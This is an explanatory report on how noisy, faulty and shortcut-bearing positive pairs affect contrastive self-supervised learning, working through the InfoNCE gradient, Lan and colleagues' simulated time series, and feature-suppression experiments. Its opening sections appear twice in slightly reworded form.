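# Noisy and faulty positive pairs in self-supervised contrastive learning

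## How contrastive learning uses positive pairs

Contrastive learning is a form of self-supervised learning, which trains a neural network using a signal from the data instead of labels from human annotators. Contrastive learning makes two randomly altered copies of each example, such as two crops of the same photograph, and adjusts the network until the two copies produce similar outputs and copies of different examples produce dissimilar ones. The trained network turns a photograph, a sound or a heart recording into a list of numbers, which a much simpler program can then sort into categories.

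Contrastive learning depends on the two copies in a positive pair having meaningful content in common. Two crops of a photograph of a dog, for example, should both show the dog. If one shows only the sofa behind the dog, the procedure still treats the crops as a match and trains the network to represent them similarly. Such mismatches occur in photographs, videos and medical recordings, and they can lower the quality of what the network learns.

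### Encoder, views and pairs

*A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) described a system called SimCLR, which makes two randomly altered copies, called views, of each photograph. This alteration, called augmentation, takes a random crop, stretches it back to full size, distorts the colours and blurs the result. Two views of the same photograph form a positive pair, and two views of different photographs form a negative pair. SimCLR takes its negatives from the same batch as the positive pair. A batch of N photographs yields 2N views, so each positive pair has the other 2(N − 1) views as negatives. With the largest batch that Chen and colleagues used, 8,192 photographs, each positive pair had 16,382 negatives.

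A network called the encoder turns each view into a representation, a vector of 2,048 numbers in SimCLR's standard version. A much smaller network, the projection head, compresses this vector to 128 numbers, and the training loss compares the compressed vectors. After training, engineers discard the head and keep the encoder.

The head is thrown away after training, even though the loss acts on it directly. Chen and colleagues found that the vector before the head gave classification results more than 10% better than the vector after it. They suspected that the head becomes insensitive to whatever the augmentation changes, and so loses information about things like colour and orientation. To check, they added random rotation to the augmentations and trained small classifiers to identify which of four rotations had been applied to a photograph. The classifiers were right 67.6% of the time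 using the encoder's output and 25.6% of the time using the head's output, which is close to the 25% expected from guessing.

Negative pairs prevent collapse, in which the network gives every input the same vector. A network trained only to make positive pairs agree could collapse and still meet its objective perfectly. Aubret, Triesch and Teulière (2026), in *Your Self-Supervised Projection Head Captures Object Co-Occurrence Statistics*, list newer methods that instead avoid collapse by making the output features statistically independent of one another, or by processing the two views with networks of different designs. These methods still align two views of one image, so a mismatched pair can harm their training too.

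Researchers usually test a trained encoder with linear evaluation. They freeze the encoder, train a linear classifier on its outputs using labelled examples, and measure accuracy on held-out examples. A linear classifier only computes weighted sums of the encoder's outputs, so a good score has to come mostly from the encoder. SimCLR's largest model reached 76.5% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard benchmark of labelled photographs, which matched a smaller network (ResNet-50) trained with labels from the start.

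Linear evaluation misses information that a linear classifier cannot extract from the features. In *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018) trained an encoder on speech, then trained a linear classifier on its frozen features to identify the speech sounds. The linear classifier got 64.6% right. A classifier with one extra layer got 72.5% from the same features, close to the 74.6% of a network trained on labels throughout.

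Supervised learning uses labels to determine which examples belong together. Contrastive learning has no labels, so it uses two views of the same example as a positive pair. The assumption, as *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning* (2025) puts it, is that augmentation preserves semantic identity.

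## How contrastive learning uses positive pairs

Contrastive learning is a form of self-supervised learning, which trains a neural network using a signal from the data itself instead of human labels. The training procedure makes two randomly altered copies of each example, such as two crops of the same photograph. It then adjusts the network to produce similar outputs for those two copies and dissimilar outputs for copies of different examples. The trained network turns a photograph, a sound or a heart recording into a list of numbers that a much simpler program can sort into categories.

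Contrastive learning depends on the two copies having something meaningful in common. Two crops of a photograph of a dog should both show the dog. If one shows the dog and the other shows only the sofa behind it, the procedure still trains the network to treat them as a match. Such mismatches occur in photographs, videos and medical recordings, and they can lower the quality of what the network learns.

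### Encoder, views and pairs

Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) described a system called SimCLR in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*. SimCLR randomly alters each photograph, a step called augmentation, and each altered copy is called a view. To make a view, it takes a random crop, stretches it back to full size, distorts the colours and blurs the result. Two views of the same photograph form a positive pair, and two views of different photographs form a negative pair. The negatives come from the same batch as the positive pair. A batch of N photographs yields 2N views, so each positive pair has the other 2(N − 1) views as negatives. The largest batch that Chen and colleagues used had 8,192 photographs, which gave each positive pair 16,382 negatives.

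A network called the encoder turns each view into a representation, a vector of 2,048 numbers in SimCLR's standard version. A much smaller network, the projection head, compresses this vector to 128 numbers, and the training loss compares the compressed vectors. After training, researchers keep only the encoder.

The head is thrown away after training because Chen and colleagues found that the vector before it gave classification results more than 10% better than the vector after it. They suspected that the head loses information about whatever the augmentation changes, such as colour and orientation. To check, they added random rotation to the augmentations and then trained small classifiers to predict which of four rotations had been applied to a photograph. The classifiers were right 67.6% of the time when given the encoder's output and 25.6% of the time when given the head's output, compared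 with 25% for guessing.

Negative pairs prevent collapse, in which the network gives every input the same vector. If training only rewarded agreement between positive pairs, collapse would achieve perfect agreement. *Your Self-Supervised Projection Head Captures Object Co-Occurrence Statistics* (Aubret, Triesch and Teulière, 2026) lists other ways to avoid collapse, such as removing correlations between the output features or processing the two views with networks of unequal design. These methods still align two views of one image, so a mismatched pair can harm their training too.

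Researchers usually test a trained encoder with linear evaluation. They freeze the encoder, train a linear classifier on its outputs using labelled examples, and measure accuracy on held-out examples. A linear classifier only computes weighted sums of the encoder's outputs, so a good score has to come mostly from the encoder. SimCLR's largest model reached 76.5% on ImageNet, a standard benchmark of labelled photographs, which matched a narrower network trained with labels from the start.

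Linear evaluation misses information in the features that a linear classifier cannot extract. In *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018) trained an encoder on speech, then trained a linear classifier on its frozen features to identify speech sounds. The linear classifier was 64.6% accurate. A classifier with one extra layer reached 72.5% on the same features, close to the 74.6% of a fully supervised network.

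Supervised learning uses labels to determine which examples belong together, while contrastive learning groups two views because they came from the same example. *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning* (2025) explicitly states the premise that augmented views should keep the semantic identity of the original. This is not checked for each pair, because checking would require labels, which the method does not use.

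Whether two views make a good positive pair also depends on the task the representation will be used for. Tian, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?*, give the example of the time of day in a photograph. An encoder that ignores it is well suited to recognising dogs but useless for telling morning from evening.

### The loss and its gradient

Van den Oord and colleagues introduced InfoNCE, the standard contrastive loss. It trains the model to pick out a view's partner from a set that also contains the negatives.

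Let u be the vector for one view, v the vector for its partner, and n₁ to nₘ the vectors for m negatives. The procedure scales every vector to length 1, so the similarity of any two is the cosine of the angle between them: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they stand at right angles, −1 if they point in opposite directions. Write s for the cosine between u and v, and s₁ to sₘ for the cosines between u and each negative. The last symbol is t, the temperature, a positive number that the engineer chooses. Then

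p = e^(s/t) / ( e^(s/t) + e^(s₁/t) + … + e^(sₘ/t) )

loss = −log p

where log is the natural logarithm. The quantity p, the softmax probability of the positive pair, is the share of the total score that goes to the true partner. It is close to 1 when v is much more similar to u than any negative is, and the loss is then close to 0.

Training changes the encoder in whatever direction lowers the loss, which is the direction of the negative gradient. Lan, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Enhancing Time Series Contrastive Learning*, worked out this gradient for one view. In the notation above it is

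−∂loss/∂u = (1/t) × [ (1 − p)v − (p₁n₁ + … + pₘnₘ) ]

where p₁ to pₘ are the negatives' own shares of the total score. Each step moves u towards v with strength (1 − p)/t and away from each negative in proportion to that negative's share. So v acts as the training target for u, and by the same formula with the letters exchanged, u acts as the target for v. Nothing else in the formula could correct a bad target. Wang and Liu (2020), in *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss*, point out that the push from all the negatives together equals the pull on the positive pair, which follows from the shares adding up to 1.

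The pull, (1 − p)/t, is stronger when the positive pair is less similar. Suppose the temperature t is 0.2, the value Lan and colleagues used, and there are ten negatives, all at cosine similarity 0 to u. Each negative adds e⁰ = 1 to the denominator, for a total of 10. A positive pair at cosine similarity 0.9 adds e^4.5, about 90, so p is about 90/100 and the pull is about 0.5. A positive pair at cosine similarity 0.1 adds only e^0.5, about 1.65, so p is about 1.65/11.65 and the pull is about 4.3.

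| Cosine of the positive pair | Softmax probability p | Loss | Pull (1 − p)/t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 2.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 1.96 | 4.29 |

The pull on the badly matched pair is more than eight times as strong as the pull on the well-matched one. The badly matched pair also produces a stronger push on each of the ten negatives, 0.43 instead of 0.05.

This weighting helps when every pair is sound. A pair at cosine 0.1 may be a hard positive, meaning two views that look very different but share meaning, such as a dog's face and the same dog's back. The encoder has the most to learn from such a pair. Chuang, Hjelm and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Contrastive Learning against Noisy Views*, note that the emphasis on hard positives speeds up training on clean data but does harm when some pairs are wrong. The formula contains only cosines, so a hard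 positive and a mismatched pair with the same cosine can get the same weight.

How much the pulls differ depends on the temperature and the number of negatives. At a temperature of 1, the pulls in the example are 0.80 and 0.90, almost equal. With the temperature back at 0.2 and a thousand negatives at cosine 0 instead of ten, they are 4.59 and 4.99, because even the good pair now holds only a small share of the total. For any fixed temperature and set of negatives, though, the less similar pair always gets the stronger pull. No single temperature suits every task. In a related calculation in *Temperature-Free Loss Function for Contrastive Learning* (2025), with one positive at cosine C and all the negatives at −C, a temperature of 0.25 gives an acceptable gradient with two candidates, but with sixteen the gradient does not approach zero as the pair nears perfect similarity.

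Temperature also controls how the push spreads over the negatives. Wang and Liu showed that a low temperature concentrates it on the negatives nearest to u, and that in the limit of zero temperature only the nearest one counts. A model they trained with this limiting loss learned nothing useful. SimCLR did best at an intermediate temperature, with a linear evaluation accuracy of 64.4% at 0.1, against 59.7% at 0.05 and 58.0% at 1. The network picked out the right partner more often at 0.05 than at 0.1 (90.5% of the time against 87.8%) but learned a worse representation, so success at the matching task is an unreliable guide to what the encoder has learned.

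van den Oord and colleagues connected the loss to mutual information, the amount that seeing one view reveals about the other: the logarithm of the number of candidates, minus the loss, can never exceed it. The connection explains less than it seems to, since Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019), in *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*, built encoders that preserved all the mutual information and still classified worse than raw pixels, and Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, showed that InfoNCE is not a valid estimate of the quantity. It does make one thing clear, which is that any shared information counts, relevant or not, so the loss does not specify which shared information the encoder should keep, a gap that Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning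 avoid shortcut solutions?*, trace to the loss itself and not to poor training.

### Noisy and faulty pairs

Lan and colleagues distinguish two ways a positive pair can fail in time series, which are measurements taken in sequence, such as heart and brain recordings.

A noisy positive pair is one in which noise far outweighs the meaningful signal in both views. Lan and colleagues give the example of a recording of brain activity during sleep, in which electrical signals from eye movements obscure the much fainter brain signal, including small spikes that can indicate early epilepsy. The interference is present before augmentation, so both views contain it. The encoder can then match the views using the eye movements alone, which Lan and colleagues call noisy alignment. Such a pair could have a high cosine and a low loss, as in the top row of the table above, even though the encoder learns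 nothing about the brain from it.

A faulty positive pair is one whose views no longer mean the same thing. For example, a heart recording may contain a ventricular premature beat, an early extra beat that doctors use in diagnosis, and augmentation may destroy that beat in one view. Permutation, one of the augmentations that Lan and colleagues apply, can easily do this because it cuts the recording into segments and shuffles their order. Only the original then shows an abnormal heart, yet the loss still pulls the two views' vectors together. The encoder learns whatever irrelevant structure the views still share, which is faulty alignment. Lan and colleagues expected faulty pairs to have low similarity and therefore, by the gradient above, to pull hard on the encoder. They tested this on simulated waves.

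The image literature mostly discusses only faulty pairs, which it calls "false positives". The term "noisy views" can mislead, because Chuang and colleagues use it for pairs with no apparent shared information, which this report calls faulty. The loss they designed to resist such pairs does not address recordings in which both views are full of the same interference.

Noisy and faulty pairs are hard to find in real data. The true noise level of a recording is usually unknown, and without labels there is no direct way to tell whether an augmentation has changed a view's meaning. The cosine and the loss are available for every pair without extra computation, but both are ambiguous. A low loss can come from a good pair or from shared noise, and a high loss can come from a faulty pair or a hard positive.

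## Simulated waves: what each kind of bad pair does to the loss

Because bad pairs are hard to identify in real recordings, Lan and colleagues simulated recordings in which they controlled the type of every pair. They trained an encoder on a mixture of noisy, faulty and normal pairs and tracked each pair's loss. Noisy pairs had small losses and faulty pairs had large ones. The large losses are easy to explain, but the small ones have at least two explanations, which lead to different expectations about real data.

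### The artificial recordings

Each artificial series is 500 points long and contains a sine, square or sawtooth wave. Lan and colleagues picked two stretches of 100 points at random, filled both with the same shape and set the remaining points to zero. They multiplied the stretches by random factors so no two series were identical. Only the shape determines a series' correct label, so a good encoder should sort the series into three groups. The training set has 3,600 series, 1,200 of each shape, and the test set has 1,800.

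Of the 3,600 training pairs, 600 are faulty. Lan and colleagues made each faulty pair by replacing the shape in only one view, for example pairing a sine wave with a square wave. This damage is cleaner than what shuffling a real heart recording would cause, because the replaced view clearly belongs to another class.

Another 600 pairs are noisy. Lan and colleagues set the noise level through the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the power of the signal divided by the power of the noise. They used settings of 50, 40, 30, 20, 10 and −30, and took the noisy pairs from the series at −30. They call a series clean if its ratio is above 1 and noisy if it is below 1, but they do not give a unit. The settings must be in decibels, because a plain ratio of powers cannot be negative. A value in decibels is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio, so at 10 the signal has ten times the power of the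 noise, and at −30 the noise has a thousand times the power of the signal.

The dividing line at 1 applies to the plain ratio, where 1 means signal and noise have equal power. In decibels, equal power is 0. This mix-up doesn't affect the results because none of the settings lies between −30 and 10 decibels. But because of that gap, every series is either fairly clean or almost entirely noise, so the experiment can't show what happens when a series is noisy but still readable.

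At −30 decibels, the noise has 1000 times the power of the wave. As a rough calculation, suppose that the noise is independent from point to point and that both powers are averages over the 500 points. The best possible detector would know the wave's exact shape, size and position and add up the evidence across the whole series. Its signal would still be only √(500/1000), or about 0.7, times the typical size of the random fluctuations in its output. Even this detector would often miss the wave, and an encoder starts with none of that knowledge. The noisy series therefore show what happens when an encoder has almost nothing except noise to learn from, but not whether it would pick noise over a signal that it could have learned.

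### The loss patterns

Lan and colleagues recorded the loss of every pair at each epoch (one pass through the training data), then calculated the mean and variance of each pair's losses across epochs. Noisy and faulty pairs both had a small variance, but the mean was relatively small for noisy pairs and large for faulty ones. Neither kind became more like normal pairs as training went on.

Part of that steadiness comes from the experiment's design. Lan and colleagues chose the faulty pairs in advance, so the same pairs were candidates for a large loss throughout training. Ordinary training applies a new random augmentation each time, so a shuffle may cut through an abnormal heartbeat in one epoch and miss it in the next. The loss of a real recording could therefore vary much more.

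Lan and colleagues also plotted the representations of the noisy pairs with t-SNE, a method that draws high-dimensional vectors as points on a flat map, keeping close neighbours together as far as possible. The noisy pairs fell in one small region of the map. Lan and colleagues interpret this as a partial collapse, in which the encoder extracts nothing that distinguishes the noisy series from one another and so gives them all nearly the same vector.

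This interpretation is plausible, but a t-SNE map is weak evidence for it. t-SNE adjusts its scale to the local density of the points, so the size of a region on the map is a poor measure of how far apart the original vectors are. Vectors with moderate cosines to one another could also form a compact patch if they were all further from the three wave shapes.

In a separate experiment, Lan and colleagues turned normal pairs into bad ones by adding strong noise to some and augmenting others excessively. They did this with clean simulated data and with real sleep recordings. In both cases, classification got worse as the share of bad pairs grew. Some of that decline may be due to having fewer normal pairs to train on, since each bad pair replaced one.

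### The argument for noisy alignment

Lan and colleagues explain the small loss of noisy pairs with an argument in four steps:

1. Every example x is the sum of a true signal z and noise ξ (the Greek letter xi).
2. If the noise is much larger than the signal in the original series, it is also much larger in both views.
3. Minimising the contrastive loss is equivalent to maximising the mutual information between the representations of the two views.
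4. When noise dominates both views, maximising that mutual information is approximately the same as maximising the mutual information between the representations of the noise alone. The encoder therefore learns patterns of the noise.

The first step is an assumption that Lan and colleagues take from Wen and Li's *Toward Understanding the Feature Learning Process of Self-supervised Contrastive Learning* (2021). The second is easy to check for the augmentations that Lan and colleagues use. Scaling multiplies signal and noise by the same factor, and permutation moves both together. Jittering adds a little random noise to every point, which makes the ratio worse. The third step overstates the connection, because the loss only gives a bound on mutual information.

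Lan and colleagues assert the fourth step without deriving it, and they omit a condition. The loss compares two views, so noise, however large, can help match them only if both views contain the same noise. The second step shows only that noise dominates each view.

Wen and Li showed why the condition matters by studying a network with one hidden layer on artificial data in which the noise is far larger than the signal. Without augmentation, the two views are identical, so their noise matches perfectly. Wen and Li proved that the loss then falls to nearly zero while the representation of each example becomes almost identical to that of its noise alone. A linear classifier trained on this representation fails however many labelled examples it gets.

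Wen and Li then changed only how the views were made. One view kept a random half of the input's coordinates, and the other kept the remaining half. The noise in the two halves is independent, so it no longer helps to match the views, but the signal is spread over all the coordinates and appears in both halves. They proved that the network then learns the signal and removes the noise, even though the noise is as large as before. Large noise alone therefore does not produce noisy alignment.

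Wen and Li's augmentation would probably not solve the problem for the series at −30 decibels. In their data, each signal feature stands out clearly along the right direction because the noise is spread over a huge number of directions. In a 500-point series with a thousand times more noise than signal, even the ideal detector described above performs badly.

*On the Comparison between Multi-modal and Single-modal Contrastive Learning*, by Huang, Han and colleagues (2024), gives a better test of whether an encoder prefers noise to a signal it could learn. Each artificial example has one part with a clean signal that gives the class and another with pure noise. The augmentation leaves the signal alone and changes the noise only slightly, so the two views share nearly all of the noise. They trained a small network on 100 such examples. The training loss fell quickly, but accuracy on new data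 stayed around 0.5, the same as guessing between two classes.

Huang and colleagues only used negatives from the other class, so the network could have matched each view to its partner using the signal alone. Instead, it mostly learned the noise in the individual training examples. They traced this to early training, when the network's response to the noise grows much faster than its response to the signal.

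When Huang and colleagues paired each example with a second type of data, as captions can accompany photographs, accuracy rose to nearly 1.0. The two types had independent noise, which fits the idea that shared noise lowers accuracy. But the second type also had a signal three times as strong, so the experiment does not separate the two effects. *Breaking Noise Shortcuts in Self-Supervised Learning via Noise-Aligned View Generation* (2026) describes a more direct intervention for photographs with added noise. Drawing the noise independently for each view improves linear evaluation accuracy.

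### Fingerprints or a cluster

Wen and Li point out that the noise in one example has almost nothing in common with the noise in another. The theoretical results suggest that an encoder can easily pick out a view's partner by representing this noise, because no other series shares it.

The augmentations would make this especially easy in the simulation. Two clean sine series differ mainly in the height and position of their waves. Scaling changes the height and permutation changes the position, so a normal view is easy to confuse with other series of the same shape. The noise within a segment keeps its pattern when the segment is moved or rescaled. A noisy view therefore retains more information about which series it came from, and its loss should be small.

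The t-SNE map instead suggests that the encoder learns only that a series is noisy and puts all such series in one place. If all the noisy series have nearly the same representation, the encoder cannot be using their noise as a fingerprint. Wen and Li argue that representations of such noise should form isolated points and hardly any clusters.

A cluster of this sort can also produce a small loss, but only if the cluster is small. The negatives include other noisy series, and if their vectors are identical to the positive partner's, they match the view equally well, which raises the loss. A view in a small cluster has fewer such negatives.

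These numbers are illustrative and do not come from the experiment. Suppose the temperature is 0.2 and a view has 360 negatives, 60 of them noisy and 100 from each of the three shapes. These are the proportions in the training set, counting a faulty pair under its original shape. Suppose also that the cosine is 1 between views in the same cluster and 0 between views in different clusters. Each view with a cosine of 1 then adds e^(1/0.2), about 148, to the denominator of the softmax probability, and each view with a cosine of 0 adds 1.

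For a noisy pair, the partner adds 148, the 60 noisy negatives add about 8,905 and the other 300 negatives add 300, for a total of about 9,353. The partner's share is 148/9,353, or 0.016, and the loss is 4.14.

For a normal pair, the partner and the 100 negatives of the same shape add about 14,990, and the other 260 negatives add 260. The partner's share falls to 0.0097, so the loss rises slightly to 4.63.

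In a faulty pair, the partner has the wrong shape and adds only 1 to the denominator of the loss, while the 100 negatives with the same shape as the view add about 14,841. The loss is 9.62.

The cluster account therefore gives the order that Lan and colleagues observed, with the lowest loss for noisy pairs, a higher loss for normal pairs and a far higher loss for faulty pairs. But noisy pairs have the lowest loss only because there are fewer noisy series than series of any one shape. If half the negatives are noisy and 60 belong to each shape, a noisy pair has more negatives in its cluster than a normal pair does. The loss of noisy pairs then rises to 5.21, and the loss of normal pairs falls to 4.14.

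If noise uniquely identifies each noisy series, the share of noisy series does not affect a noisy pair's loss. Each noisy series then has a cosine of 1 with its partner and 0 with every negative, which gives a loss of 1.23 at both shares.

| Type of pair | Loss with 60 of 360 negatives noisy | Loss with 180 of 360 negatives noisy |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy, if all noisy series form one cluster | 4.14 | 5.21 |
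| Noisy, if noise identifies each series | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| Normal | 4.63 | 4.14 |
| Faulty | 9.62 | 9.13 |

In the cluster account, the order of noisy and normal pairs reverses when noisy series outnumber the series of each shape. With three equally common shapes, this happens once noisy series exceed a quarter of the data. The threshold falls with more classes. It would be a sixth for five equally common classes, the number of sleep stages in one of Lan and colleagues' real datasets, and about 2% for 44, the number of diagnostic classes in their heart recordings. These figures are only indications of how easily the order could change, because real classes are not equally common and an encoder's clusters need not match them.

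Lan and colleagues do not test this. They could have done so in their experiment with a growing share of bad pairs, but they used it to measure classification performance, not to compare the losses of noisy and normal pairs. Another direct check would be to measure the cosines between representations of different noisy series. Cosines near 1 would support the cluster account, and cosines near 0 would support the fingerprint account.

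The difference matters in practice because Lan and colleagues built an algorithm that treats an unusually small loss as a sign of a noisy pair. If noise identifies each series, a small loss should indicate noise whatever the share of noisy recordings. If the noisy recordings form a cluster, the algorithm would work when they are rare but could flag good recordings when noisy ones are common. Both accounts could be partly true, since an encoder might place all noisy series in the same area and still keep small differences between them.

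### The argument for faulty alignment

Lan and colleagues' argument about faulty pairs is better supported, because its central step is the gradient of the loss, which they derive in full. Each view is the other's training target, so a view that has lost its meaning is a wrong target.

They also make two claims that do not follow from the gradient. They say that faulty pairs usually have low similarity because their patterns over time differ, and that the encoder ends up extracting wrong or meaningless information that the two views happen to share.

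The simulation supports the claim about similarity. A loss that stays large throughout training means the two views stay far apart compared with the negatives. But the case was favourable, since Lan and colleagues gave the second view the shape of a different class. Milder damage could leave the two views quite similar, and the pair's loss might look normal.

The large loss is some evidence against the other claim. A sine view and a square view share some irrelevant structure, such as two active stretches on a flat background, and the loss would have fallen if the encoder had learned to match them by it. Lan and colleagues describe the encoder as expending considerable effort trying to align the pair, which fits the large loss better than successful alignment does.

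Faulty pairs can still do harm without ever being aligned. In the illustration, the pull between the two views, (1 − p)/t, is almost equally strong for a faulty pair (5.00) and a normal one (4.95), so the difference in effect comes mainly from its direction. The two vectors of a normal pair already coincide, so pulling one towards the other does not turn it. The vectors of a faulty pair are at right angles, so the whole pull turns the sine view towards the square waves. The 600 faulty pairs therefore keep pulling the three groups together, while the normal pairs and the negatives hold them apart.

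### Comparison with wrong labels

Lan and colleagues took the idea of watching the loss from research on supervised learning with wrong labels. The two problems are related because each view in a contrastive pair acts as a label for the other, so a faulty pair is like a cat photo labeled "dog".

A standard approach to wrong labels is small-loss selection, which keeps the examples with the smallest losses and treats them as correctly labelled. It works because a network tends to learn general patterns before it memorises exceptions. Most photographs of cats are labelled "cat", so early in training the few labelled "dog" have large losses. *Meta Learning Dynamic Center* (2025) describes a method that still uses small-loss selection to choose its initial set of clean examples.

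As expected from this research, the faulty pairs in the simulation have a large loss, and small-loss selection would remove them. The loss of a wrongly labelled example can fall later in training, once the network has memorised the label, but the faulty pairs kept their large loss throughout. Constantly changing views may make a pair harder to memorise than a fixed label, although Lan and colleagues did not investigate the reason.

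Noisy pairs are an exception to the rule that bad training examples have a high loss. A wrong label raises the loss because it contradicts what the network has learned from other examples. The two views of a noisy series contain the same interference, so they don't contradict each other. Small-loss selection would therefore keep noisy pairs and favour them over normal ones.

In the simulated dataset, noisy pairs make up 600 of the 3,600 training pairs, or about 17%. If the losses separated the three types perfectly, discarding the 600 pairs with the largest losses would remove every faulty pair, and noisy pairs would then make up 20% of the remaining 3,000. Keeping only the 1,800 pairs with the smallest losses would raise their share to 33%.

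Small losses can mislead in supervised learning too. *Learning Discriminative Dynamics with Label Corruption for Noisy Label Detection* (2024) reports that signals such as the training loss give an incomplete picture of the model's behaviour and do not carry over well to different types of label noise. Errors that follow a pattern can have small losses because a network can learn them. If annotators label every photograph of a wolf as "dog", the network can learn that mistake as easily as a correct rule. Shared noise in a positive pair poses a similar problem, since it is regular enough for the encoder to learn.

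## Colour against shape: why a shared but irrelevant feature can win

In the simulated series at −30 decibels, noise hid the signal. An encoder can also fail to learn the relevant feature when both views show it clearly. Suppose a training image contains a red circle and the augmentation crops it without changing the colours, so both views show a red circle. If few of the negatives are red, an encoder that represents only colour can match the two views and reach a low loss without being able to tell a circle from a pentagon.

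Researchers call this feature suppression, where the encoder fails to represent a useful feature because another is enough to keep the loss low. Colour is the shortcut here, a feature that is easy to learn and lowers the loss but does not help with the later task. Both views show the same circle, so the pair is neither noisy nor faulty. Discarding suspicious pairs would not help, because every pair is correctly matched and contains the shortcut.

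### Two encoders with the same loss

Robinson and colleagues proved that an encoder can reach the lowest InfoNCE loss whether it keeps a given feature or discards it. They treat each example as a combination of independent features, such as colour and shape, and assume that views of different examples are never identical. With an unlimited number of negatives, the loss splits into two parts. The alignment part is lowest when the two views of each example have the same vector. The uniformity part is lowest when the vectors of different examples spread evenly over the sphere of vectors of length 1.

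An encoder that outputs only a vector for colour achieves perfect alignment, because two views of one example have the same colour. Robinson and colleagues assume that the values of each feature are spread evenly over a sphere, so the encoder's uniformity is also optimal. The same argument applies to an encoder that outputs only shape, so the two encoders have equal losses even though only the second keeps shape.

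The assumption of an even spread is strong. In a dataset with ten equally common colours, about a tenth of the negatives share the positive pair's colour, so an encoder that also represented shape would get a lower loss. The proof shows only that suppression can persist even with perfect training. *Your contrastive learning problem is secretly a distribution alignment problem* (2025) repeats the analysis and attributes suppression to the uniformity part of the loss, which a single evenly spread feature can minimise.

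### Trifeature and STL-digits

Robinson and colleagues then looked for suppression in trained encoders. They used SimCLR to train 33 encoders on Trifeature, a dataset of 100,000 artificial images that each combine one of ten colours, one of ten shapes and one of ten textures. They varied the temperature and the difficulty of the negatives, and left out SimCLR's usual colour distortion, so colour survived in both views. They then used linear classifiers to predict colour, shape and texture from each frozen encoder. The encoders with lower loss gave better predictions of colour but worse ones of shape and texture.

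Each image in the second dataset, STL-digits, has nine copies of a handwritten digit on a photograph of an object. Among seven encoders, those with lower loss tended to recognize the digit better and the object worse.

These correlations partly reflect training temperature, because Robinson and colleagues measured every loss at a temperature of 0.5, whatever temperature they had used in training. An encoder trained at 0.5 had minimised almost exactly the quantity they measured, while one trained at a much lower temperature had minimised something else. The experiment shows that choosing the encoder with the lowest loss would have given one that was poor at shape, but it does not show that more training on one fixed loss makes an encoder worse at shape.

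The difficulty of the matching task affected what the same encoders learned. With a high temperature and easy negatives, they represented colour well but shape and texture badly. Colour is so easy that it can be predicted well even from an untrained encoder. A low temperature or harder negatives improved both shape and texture but made colour worse. On STL-digits, when the task was too easy, object recognition was worse after training than before.

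A second result from Robinson and colleagues helps explain this trade-off. If all the negatives have the same colour as the positive pair, colour cannot distinguish the view's partner from the negatives, and every encoder that minimises the loss discards it. Hard negatives are those the encoder currently represents as similar to the view. If the encoder relies on colour, they will tend to share the view's colour, so concentrating on them pushes the encoder towards shape and away from colour.

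A later test found a milder exchange. Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Unlearned*, trained SimCLR on Trifeature at three temperatures:

| Temperature | Shape accuracy | Texture accuracy | Colour accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 66% | 91% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 81% | 99% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 44% | 92% | 100% |

Colour stayed perfect at every temperature, and shape was best at a middle temperature, not the lowest. Robinson and colleagues also used temperatures as low as 0.05, so the loss of colour may appear only below the range Zhang and colleagues tried. The training method also matters. MoCo-v2, a contrastive method that keeps a queue of stored negatives, reached 85% on shape.

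### The random-bits experiment

A year before Robinson and colleagues' proof, Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, measured suppression while controlling how much irrelevant information the views shared. They drew a random integer for each image, wrote it in binary and added one channel per binary digit to the image's red, green and blue channels. Every pixel in an added channel was set to that digit. The augmentation altered only the colour channels, so both views contained the same integer.

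In tests on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet, adding a few bits made linear evaluation accuracy fall quickly. On CIFAR-10, fewer than 15 added bits made the representation ignore the colour channels completely. Other contrastive losses, other batch sizes and a stored queue of negatives did not prevent the fall. A lower temperature helped slightly, but lowered accuracy when there were no added bits. In a preliminary test, accuracy also fell with BYOL, a method without negatives.

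This is the clearest available example of an encoder aligning noise. The bits are random, so they carry no information about the class, but they are identical in the two views, which is the condition missing from Lan and colleagues' argument about noisy pairs. The photographs are undamaged, and the encoder learns well from them without the extra channels, so the bits must cause the failure.

Chen, Luo and Li attribute the effect to saturation. A batch contains a limited number of images, so a few bits are enough to tell them apart, and the loss then cannot fall much further. For a rough calculation, suppose that the temperature is 0.2 and a batch has 1,024 images, which gives each view 2,046 negatives. Suppose also that the encoder represents only the random integer, with a cosine of 1 between views that share the integer and 0 between views that do not.

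| Random bits | Average number of negatives with the same integer | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,046 | 7.62 |
| 5 | 64 | 4.36 |
| 10 | 2 | 2.82 |
| 15 | 0.06 | 2.70 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 2.69 |

With ten bits, the loss is within 0.13 of its value for unlimited bits. Learning the photograph too could lower the loss by little more than 0.13, because the vectors of so many images cannot all point away from one another. The loss could fall further with a bigger batch, but each extra bit doubles the number of images needed. Chen, Luo and Li point out that 30 bits would take a batch of more than a billion images.

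Accuracy already drops when the number of bits is small, even though at five bits the loss could still fall by 1.67 if the encoder also learned from the photograph. Saturation therefore does not fully explain the drop in accuracy.

A meaningful feature can also win. In another test, Chen, Luo and Li placed two handwritten digits on one canvas, keeping the first at 20 pixels wide and enlarging the second. When both were 20 pixels wide, features from SimCLR at a temperature of 0.2 gave 98.7% accuracy on the first digit. When the second was 80 pixels wide, accuracy on the first fell to 20.3%, close to the 16.5% of an untrained network, but accuracy on the second was 99.4%. A network trained with labels still recognised the small digit 99.0% of the time.

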